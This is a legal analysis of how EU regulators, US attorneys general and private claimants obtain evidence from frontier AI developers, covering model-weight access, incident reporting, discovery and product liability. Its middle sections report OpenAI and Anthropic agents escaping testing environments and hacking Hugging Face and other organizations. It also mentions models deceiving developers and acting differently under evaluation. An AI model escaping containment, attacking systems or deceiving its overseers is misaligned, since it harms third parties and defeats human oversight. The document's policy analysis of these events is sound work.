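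The European Commission's implementing regulation on evaluations and proceedings sets out the rest of the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission opens formal proceedings, it is considering a fine but has not found that the developer broke the law.

If the Commission still suspects an infringement after investigating, it sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The Commission may disregard anything that arrives late. The AI regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request under competition procedure.

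The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It is entitled to every document those findings mention, with confidential passages removed. A small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest without redactions, but they may not share it with the developer. As a result, the developer's own engineers may be unable to read a technical document even when they are the best people to spot a mistake in it. The outside experts can ask for a version that the developer may see, but the Commission grants this only in exceptional cases. Neither the developer nor the outside experts can normally see the internal papers of the Commission or the scientific panel.

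The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen a closed case if the developer gave incomplete or misleading information, if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the model's risks change significantly.

### What access to a model can include

Article 92 mentions access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software uses a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The implementing regulation is much more specific and lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that largely determine how the model behaves. The Commission can also ask for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. Access can extend to every level that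 the developer's own employees have.

The level of access determines what an evaluation can find. An evaluator using the ordinary API usually tests the model with its safety filters on, and the model may refuse a dangerous request. An evaluator with internal access could switch off the filters and find out what someone who stole the weights could do with them. An evaluator who can alter the system's state can also check whether the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test.

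The Commission must specify the access it wants and set a deadline, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A developer could object, for example, that a question about its copyright policy doesn't justify handing over the weights. But the developer may not impose technical restrictions that seriously impede the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum standards for speed and capacity so that a slow connection doesn't ruin the tests.

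The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions, work out what the AI Office suspected and adjust the model before the next round. But without those logs, the developer has no record of its own to use in disputing the results and has to rely on what the Commission discloses.

The Commission may have outside experts carry out evaluations. It can choose them through an open call, through EU procurement procedures or directly from the scientific panel. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, probably because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for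 the companies that build them. The developer can object to an expert in writing.

Anyone with access to the weights could leak them. The Commission must assess the experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The regulation sets no particular technical standard for security.

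A developer cannot withhold documents from the Commission just because they contain business secrets, but the secrets affect who else may see them. The Commission can require a company to justify its confidentiality claims for each document and to supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. The Commission can disclose even a real secret to another party if the need is strong enough, but it must first give the owner at least a week to object. People who see documents through access to the file may use them only in that case or in related proceedings about the AI Act, which makes them less useful to anyone suing for damages.

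### What regulators receive without asking

A regulator cannot request a document about a problem it has never heard of. The AI laws partly address this by requiring developers to send or publish information regularly.

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, though the public may see only a summary. In California and New York, an attorney general can compare developers' published frameworks with news reports before sending the developer any questions. California's SB 53 allows redactions, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must keep the unredacted information for five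 years. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

All three laws require incident reports too.

| Law | Incidents that a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
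| California SB 53 | Stolen or altered weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate public authority for imminent risks |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as in California | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |

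The American definitions exclude many incidents. If a model breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, SB 53 probably requires a report only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. The European definition is wider but unclear in borderline cases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argued that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

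There has already been a dispute over the reporting threshold. In *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, Euractiv quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The article noted that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. A developer that reports an incident may be giving the regulator evidence of its own breach, and without leniency it has no assurance of a lower fine, so it has a reason to interpret the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

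Under California's SB 53, the reports go to an emergency agency, while the attorney general enforces the law. The agency may pass the reports on to other state bodies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a prospective claimant cannot get them by filing a records request.

Employees can provide some of the evidence a regulator lacks. The AI Office promises to treat reports made through its whistleblower tool confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's whistleblower directive also prohibits retaliation against employees, contractors and job applicants. It would probably give little protection to an engineer working in California under an American contract, so anonymity matters more to that engineer.

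SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if no law has been broken. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's labor law protects employees who report illegal conduct or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

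### Investigative demands by attorneys general

A US state attorney general can collect evidence before filing a lawsuit. California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the attorney general, issue subpoenas for documents and testimony and send written questions during an investigation. New York's attorney general can issue subpoenas when investigating repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. These powers come from general state law and predate the AI statutes.

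The attorney general does not need proof of a violation to issue a subpoena. The California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that a subpoena is valid if the agency may make the inquiry, the demand is not too vague, and the information is reasonably relevant. If a developer had promised to test its models for biological weapons risk, the attorney general could demand the results for the latest model and question under oath the person who was supposed to run the test.

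The AI Office cannot force an individual engineer to testify, but it can fine a developer that ignores a request. An attorney general, by contrast, has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena if the recipient refuses to comply. SB 53 also does not expressly give the attorney general the power to test a model. An attorney general might be able to subpoena test logs and perhaps even the weights, but I know of no law that clearly entitles a state to the kind of access to a working model that Article 92 provides.

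Federal agencies have similar tools. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, can issue civil investigative demands for documents, written answers and testimony. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic such demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. The FTC does not enforce SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so it would need to show an unfair or deceptive practice under its own statute.

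### The first European inquiry

The summer's hacks of Hugging Face and three other organizations by OpenAI and Anthropic models were also the AI Office's first test. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, officials said that both companies had briefed it before the incidents became public and would provide more information (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

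Within weeks, the Commission sent requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. The requests, dated 24 August, included additional questions on risk for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described them as the first use of the new powers, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in all. By then Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

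On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin). The panel was holding a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Its experts warned that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

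Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Stanciuc places the requests to the two companies in October, so it is unclear whether the questions about the hacks were part of the August round.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to a spokesperson cited by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

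Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies but might not open them until January. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

The inquiry suggests that voluntary disclosure and formal powers work best together. The companies briefed the Commission on what had happened, and formal requests let it ask about matters they had left out. However, as far as is publicly known, the only evidence the AI Office has received from the two companies is their own account, and no evaluation under Article 92 has been publicly reported.

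### Whether the Act covers testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. Besides the exception in the definition of a general-purpose model, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market or into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters had not foreseen escapes of this kind.

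A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but thought the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

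This intuitive comparison does not fit the wording of Article 2(8) very well. The exclusion depends on whether a company has put the model on the market or into service, and an agent that breaks out of a test does neither on the company's behalf. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being a laboratory exercise once the model reaches the open internet. But the Act defines real-world testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned to test these agents on Hugging Face.

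A better argument that the Act covers work before release rests on Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release fell outside the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for developers also treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which fits this reading. A developer would reply that Article 55 covers development only of models that it later puts on the market, and that a specific exclusion should prevail over a single word in a general duty.

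Whether the exclusion for testing before release applies may depend on which models the companies were testing. A developer could hardly rely on it for a model already on sale in the EU. A company with other models on the European market also has to answer questions about how it manages their risks, and it may use the same containment and monitoring practices for those models as for the ones it was testing. The AI Office can therefore collect much of the evidence it wants without first deciding how far the exclusion goes. A court might have to decide that if the Commission fines either company.

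Timing is also a problem. Developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only a year later, as the Future of Life Institute explains. Both companies disclosed the hacks before that date. A company fined for something that ended in July 2026 could object that the provision on fines did not yet apply. The Commission would have a stronger case over failings that continued into August, such as a risk assessment that a company knew to be inadequate and did not correct. Its November questions about what the companies changed after the incidents are likely to produce evidence on whether failings continued.

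## How a claimant obtains evidence

A regulator can demand a developer's records before deciding whether to accuse it of anything, but a private claimant usually has to sue first. American courts then offer discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most European courts have nothing as broad, although a new EU directive gives people injured by defective software a limited right to the manufacturer's evidence.

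### Getting past the first motion

A US lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the facts and the legal claims. The claimant writes it without having seen the defendant's internal documents. In federal court, the alleged facts must make the claim plausible. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and confirmed in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) that it applies to all civil cases. The judge assumes the specific facts are true but ignores bare conclusions, such as a statement that the company was careless.

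This is awkward for someone who suspects that a developer skipped a safety test, because the proof is in the developer's files. Courts make some allowance by letting a claimant allege facts "on information and belief", which means having reason to think them true without direct knowledge. California's state courts also ask for less detail about matters the defendant knows better than the claimant. The safety frameworks that large developers must now publish under SB 53 should help too, since a claimant can quote a company's promise and describe conduct that seems to break it.

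The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, called a demurrer in California's state courts, arguing that the claimant would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. OpenAI filed such a motion in September 2026 in a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no such duty, the case can end before the claimant sees any internal documents about what the company's monitoring detected.

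Federal judges may postpone discovery while they consider a motion to dismiss. In California's state courts, a claimant can demand documents ten days after serving the lawsuit, and a pending demurrer (the state's equivalent of a motion to dismiss) does not automatically stop discovery.

### What discovery can reach

In US federal court, a party can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as the request is proportionate to the case and the material isn't legally privileged. Claimants can request documents, send written questions and question witnesses under oath in a deposition. They can also subpoena outsiders such as former employees, independent testers or a cloud provider. In this respect, an American claimant has more power than the EU's AI Office.

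Two disputes show how much evidence a claimant can obtain. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's corporate structure, the company's co-founder Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025 about a 52-page memorandum he had written for the board on chief executive Sam Altman's conduct. In copyright suits by the *New York Times* and others, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, despite its objections about users' privacy. Musk and the *Times* could afford to fight for this material, but most injured people depend on a lawyer who will work for a share of the damages.

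A company can withhold confidential communications in which it seeks legal advice, along with material prepared for litigation. But it cannot protect a fact just by telling it to a lawyer. If a model failed a test, the claimant can ask the engineers for the result, though perhaps not for the company lawyers' memo about it. A developer that puts lawyers in charge of its safety reviews can therefore make some of the records harder to obtain.

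Companies must preserve relevant evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavorable to it. Courts can also speed up the production of evidence. In October 2026 a federal judge in California ordered OpenAI to produce some documents on a faster schedule in Apple's trade secrets suit against it. The judge called Apple's concerns about the preservation of evidence "well-taken", according to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*.

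### Trade secrets and access to the model

A company cannot normally refuse discovery on the grounds that the material contains trade secrets, but it can ask the judge for a protective order limiting who may see them. Such orders often have an "attorneys' eyes only" tier, which keeps the most sensitive documents from the claimants themselves.

Source code gets stricter treatment. Under the model order of the federal court in San Francisco, the company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, where the other side's lawyers and approved experts can read it and print limited extracts. OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements for its training data in the copyright cases. This leaves the claimant dependent on the defendant's equipment. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased search results that the *Times*'s team had stored on machines OpenAI supplied. The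 newspaper's lawyers did not accuse the engineers of doing it deliberately.

A claimant might also want to run the model. Federal rules let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, which could cover running the exact version that caused the harm. Such access could be very important because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so an expert who wants to recreate a user's experience of it needs the company's cooperation or a court order.

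A claimant would find it harder to obtain the model's weights. In a 1992 injury case, a California appeals court refused to make the tire company Bridgestone/Firestone reveal a rubber formula because the claimants had not shown that they needed it. A developer could similarly argue that a claimant does not need the weights if an expert can question the model and observe its answers. The European Commission can obtain the weights more easily because its own regulation expressly lets it ask for them.

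Protective orders also limit what a claimant can do with the evidence, usually by forbidding lawyers from passing confidential documents to journalists, regulators or other victims without permission. The public is more likely to see a document once someone files it with an important motion or uses it at trial, because the judge then needs a strong reason to keep it secret.

### Expert witnesses

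Few jurors could judge a model's safety tests unaided, so both sides will need experts. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a federal judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before the jury hears the testimony. The judge can consider whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate and whether the field accepts it. California's Supreme Court gave the state's judges a similar duty to exclude speculative expert opinions in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

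An expert can test whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations by running hundreds of such conversations and counting the failures. Showing that a better risk assessment would have prevented a particular cyberattack would be much harder. The expert would have to estimate what the assessment would have found, what managers would have done about it and whether the attacker could have used another model, and there are few established methods for doing so. A claimant whose only expert on causation is excluded usually loses without a trial.

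### Settlement, time and cost

Fewer than one in a hundred federal civil cases reach trial. Many settle, often on terms that the parties agree to keep secret. Protective orders also commonly require each side to return or destroy the other's confidential documents when the case ends. The parties to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over a Florida teenager's death, agreed in January 2026 to settle without publishing the terms. A few states limit secrecy. Florida, for example, prohibits court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard.

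Federal cases that go to trial typically take about three years to get there. California generally gives claimants five years to bring a case to trial.

The available figures on cost are old and mostly about simpler disputes. Emery Lee and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed lawyers in federal cases that closed in late 2008. In cases with some discovery, the median cost including lawyers' fees was $15,000 for claimants and $20,000 for defendants, but one case in twenty cost claimants more than $280,000. Discovery between large organizations can cost far more. Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras of the RAND Corporation examined 57 large productions of electronic documents in 2012 and found a median cost of $1.8 million. The cost of a case about the safety testing of a frontier model would probably be closer to the RAND figure than to that of a typical federal case. The party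 that produces the documents normally pays for the work, so a developer may settle partly to avoid the bill.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in state court in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October by the law firm Edelson PC, makes seven claims, including product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in relatives, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note.

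The parents had the most important evidence before they sued, because they found the conversations on Adam's devices after his death. Their lawyers wrote that OpenAI's role would otherwise "have remained hidden forever". The lawyers could quote the conversations and count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT.

The complaint also gives scores from OpenAI's moderation technology, which estimates the probability that a message concerns self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of zero. The lawyers may have produced these scores themselves with the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. In that case the scores would show what the tool could detect. Only OpenAI's records could show what its systems flagged at the time and whether any employee saw those flags.

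The family relied on public material for evidence about OpenAI's safety work. In July 2022, OpenAI's published guidelines required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. By May 2024, TIME reported, they said that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation", while also forbidding it to encourage self-harm. The family alleges that a further change in February 2025 removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content. These documents changed the family's legal theory. The original complaint alleged reckless indifference, but a summary of the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), described the new theory as intentional misconduct.

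The family also used a report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam had used, scored 100 percent on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before release. The report supports that inference but does not prove it, because OpenAI may have run other, unpublished tests.

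Press reports are the source of both the allegation that OpenAI compressed months of planned testing into one week and an unnamed employee's remark that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. The family also alleges that Altman overruled safety staff who had asked for more time. Its complaint names ten "John Doe" employees as defendants because the family did not yet know who had approved the shortened schedule. California lets claimants fill in such names later. OpenAI held the test plans, the staff's requests and the record of the release decision.

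Defendants can also use discovery to demand evidence from claimants, which can be painful for a bereaved family. OpenAI asked for a list of attendees at Adam's memorial, together with photographs, videos and eulogies. Dataconomy's *The OpenAI lawsuit over a teen's death just took a darker turn* (2025) suggested that the company might want to subpoena friends and relatives. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly asked for memorial guest list in teen suicide case* also reported that the family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment". A court could well find some of this material relevant, because friends may know about other causes of Adam's distress, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed the eulogies.

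In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. It accused the family of quoting the conversations selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so the public cannot compare them with the family's quotations. No verdict or settlement appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

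OpenAI now faces many similar demands for evidence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private claimants in one week in October. Both groups can use discovery, and the attorneys general could also issue subpoenas before they sued.

### How European claimants start

In most EU countries, claimants have to build a case largely from evidence they already hold. A German court can order a company to produce a document, but the claimant generally has to identify it and explain what it would prove. A request for everything about a model's safety testing would fail. Ireland and Cyprus, whose legal systems derive from English law, allow broader discovery.

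Users can get some evidence without going to court. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, and the company normally has a month to answer. This should cover a user's conversations and perhaps any safety flags attached to the account. It does not cover general records about the model. The regulation also does not protect the data of dead people, so a bereaved family would depend on national law.

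European claimants can also ask an American court for evidence. Section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code lets federal judges order people and companies in their district to provide evidence for a foreign proceeding. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that judges may do this even if the foreign court could not have ordered the same disclosure. Judges may also refuse, as a lower court later did in that case. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so this may be European claimants' best chance of obtaining a wide range of internal records, but they would have to pay lawyers in two countries.

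### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were at fault. According to its recitals, software products include AI systems, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system should be treated as its manufacturer.

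The directive lets individuals claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Companies cannot claim, so the directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the OpenAI agent's attack. It also does not cover purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination, although other laws may.

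The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, including a product launched on 9 December. Many summaries say "after 9 December 2026", but a correction published in May 2026 changed that wording. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which gives claimants no right to disclosure.

An AI product's launch date may be hard to determine. ChatGPT has been available since 2022, but OpenAI has changed the underlying model many times. Under the recitals, software counts as newly available from the time an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it. A major new model would probably count as a substantial modification, but a small adjustment would not. A person injured in 2027 by an unmodified model from mid-2026 could therefore have no right to disclosure under the directive.

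### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 lets a person who is already suing for compensation ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. The claimant must first present "facts and evidence sufficient to support the plausibility of the claim". American federal courts also require plausibility, but they let the claimant rely on allegations alone, without the supporting evidence that Article 9 requires. A family with chat logs like the Raines' would probably have enough evidence, but a victim of a cyberattack who only suspects that the attacker used a particular model might not.

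The court must then limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. The recitals warn against "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information, which rules out the broadest requests made in American lawsuits. A claimant might get test results on how a chatbot responds to teenagers in distress, but probably not every internal message about its launch.

The court must weigh the protection of trade secrets, but a company cannot avoid disclosure simply by claiming that the evidence contains them. Judges must be able to keep these secrets confidential during and after the case. They can restrict who reads a document or attends a hearing, or allow access only to redacted copies.

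Article 9 goes further than many national rules on how companies must present evidence. A court can require an accessible and understandable format if the cost is proportionate, and according to the recitals, companies should compile new documents from existing information where necessary. A developer might have to summarize thousands of test results instead of handing over the raw files. If a defendant fails to disclose evidence, the court presumes that its product was defective. Defendants can also request evidence from claimants once they show why they need it.

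Another difference from American practice is that many member states do not protect a company's communications with its in-house lawyers, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A court in one of these states could therefore order a company to disclose an internal legal memo about a safety problem, even though an American claimant could not obtain the same memo.

The directive applies only to evidence at the defendant's disposal and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A person injured by a mental health app built on another company's model could obtain the app maker's records, but the model's developer probably holds its safety tests. The claimant would do better to sue both, which the directive allows if the model was a defective component of the app. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue its importer or authorized representative.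 A European subsidiary sued in that role might argue that records held in San Francisco are not at its disposal.

### Which countries have the new rules in place

An EU directive generally binds companies only through national legislation, and member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs for this directive. By August, according to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

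Germany has since passed its law. The Bundestag scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the law's passage that week. The law applies to apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria was late. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*).

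In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant cannot rely directly on Article 9 against a private company. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the claimant may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay, but both are poor substitutes for a clear right to the documents.

The national laws will also differ. According to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026), Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to compile new documents. Finland's draft limits such orders to existing evidence and does not allow them to be enforced by fines or bailiffs. Finnish claimants would depend on the presumption of defectiveness to put pressure on a company that refuses.

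### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 for cases in which someone was at fault. It would have let an injured person, before suing, ask a court to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if the company had already refused a direct request. The person would have had to present facts and evidence that made a claim plausible. If the company then disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

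Under the proposal, if a company had broken a rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court could also have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to show that this link was reasonably likely and that the output or failure had caused the harm. Because the proposal built on national liability law, it could have helped businesses and victims of discrimination, who cannot use the Product Liability Directive.

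In February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement between Parliament and the member states. It withdrew the proposal later that year. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, connects the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

Parliament was divided over the proposed directive. Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who was drafting the internal market committee's opinion, rejected the whole text and welcomed its planned withdrawal (Agence Europe, *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*). The committee concluded in May 2025 that the law was premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Axel Voss, the German Christian Democrat leading the work in the legal affairs committee, defended the directive. He argued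 that one set of rules would be simpler for companies than 27 national liability laws, though he was willing to drop the text if it added no value (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*).

The summer's hacking incidents revived the argument. In an October 2026 debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook and that parts of it were not yet in force. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, argued for new legislation in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

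The AI Act gives victims neither compensation nor access to a developer's files, so Kokalari's reply does not solve their problem. But reviving the 2022 text unchanged would do little to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Its disclosure right covered only high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and the Commission wrote it before the AI Act had any rules for general-purpose models. Claimants would need a broader right to obtain a frontier developer's risk assessments.

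### The records that would show a breach

Much of the evidence that a developer broke a safety duty is likely to be in its evaluations, its employees' warnings and the record of who approved a release. An American claimant whose case survives a motion to dismiss has a reasonable chance of getting all of these, while a claimant under the new European rules will probably get less.

| Record | US lawsuit | Claim under the new Product Liability Directive |
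|---|---|---|
| The user's conversations | Often on the user's own devices; otherwise through discovery | Often on the user's own devices; living users can also request their data |
| Safety evaluations | Available if relevant to the harm, usually under a protective order | Available if relevant to the alleged defect and the request is specific enough |
| Internal warnings | Available unless privileged; the claimant can also question employees under oath | Uncertain, because the claimant need not prove fault |
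| Release decisions | Available on the same terms as warnings | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Access to the model for testing | Possible, but the claimant may have to show a need for it | No express right; depends on national procedure |
| Records held by other companies | Available by subpoena | Depends on national procedure |

Not having to prove fault is generally an advantage for European claimants, but it can make internal evidence harder to obtain. An American family that alleges negligence can demand to know what managers knew, because their knowledge is part of the case. Under the directive, the court asks whether the product was safe enough, so a manager's decision to ignore a warning may be irrelevant. The warning could become relevant if the developer argues, where national law allows it, that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. The claimant then has a good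 reason to ask for the company's internal warnings.

American claimants are also limited to relevant evidence. The Raines can ask how OpenAI tested GPT-4o for conversations about self-harm, but they would struggle to justify a request for its biological weapons tests. The frontier laws mainly concern records like the weapons tests. Unless a model contributes to an attack or another serious incident, there may be no injured person whose lawsuit makes those tests relevant. In that case, only a regulator or an attorney general can demand them.

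## What each route has to prove

Records from a developer's files help an enforcer only if they prove something the law requires the enforcer to prove. The European Commission and a state attorney general must prove that a developer broke a rule. An injured claimant must also prove that the developer's conduct caused a loss, and proving this is often the hardest part of a case about AI.

### The Commission's case for a fine

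To fine a company for breaching the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, the Commission must show that the company is the model's provider, that it infringed one of those duties, and that it did so intentionally or negligently. The Commission does not have to prove harm or causation. Harm can still affect the size of the fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

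The Court of Justice defined negligence for such fines in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case. A company is at least negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the rules. The regulator does not have to name a guilty employee or show that senior managers knew. The ruling concerned a different regulation, but the AI Act also requires intent or negligence, and the Court uses the same test for competition fines.

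A developer that never assessed its model's risks would have little defense, but one that assessed them poorly could have more, because Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how thoroughly. The code of practice partly fills this gap. Until the EU has a harmonized technical standard, developers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while those that have not signed it must show that they comply by other adequate means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories keep their commitments.

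A developer that signs the code can still be found in breach of the Act, because under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission must prove a breach of the Act rather than of the code. But a signatory that promised outside testing and skipped it would struggle to argue that it did not know what the Act required.

The AI Act does not state how strong the Commission's evidence must be. In competition cases, EU courts require the Commission to have evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that the infringement took place. No single document has to prove everything, but the judges resolve any remaining doubt in the company's favor. They would probably apply the same standard under the AI Act, because the standard rests partly on the presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

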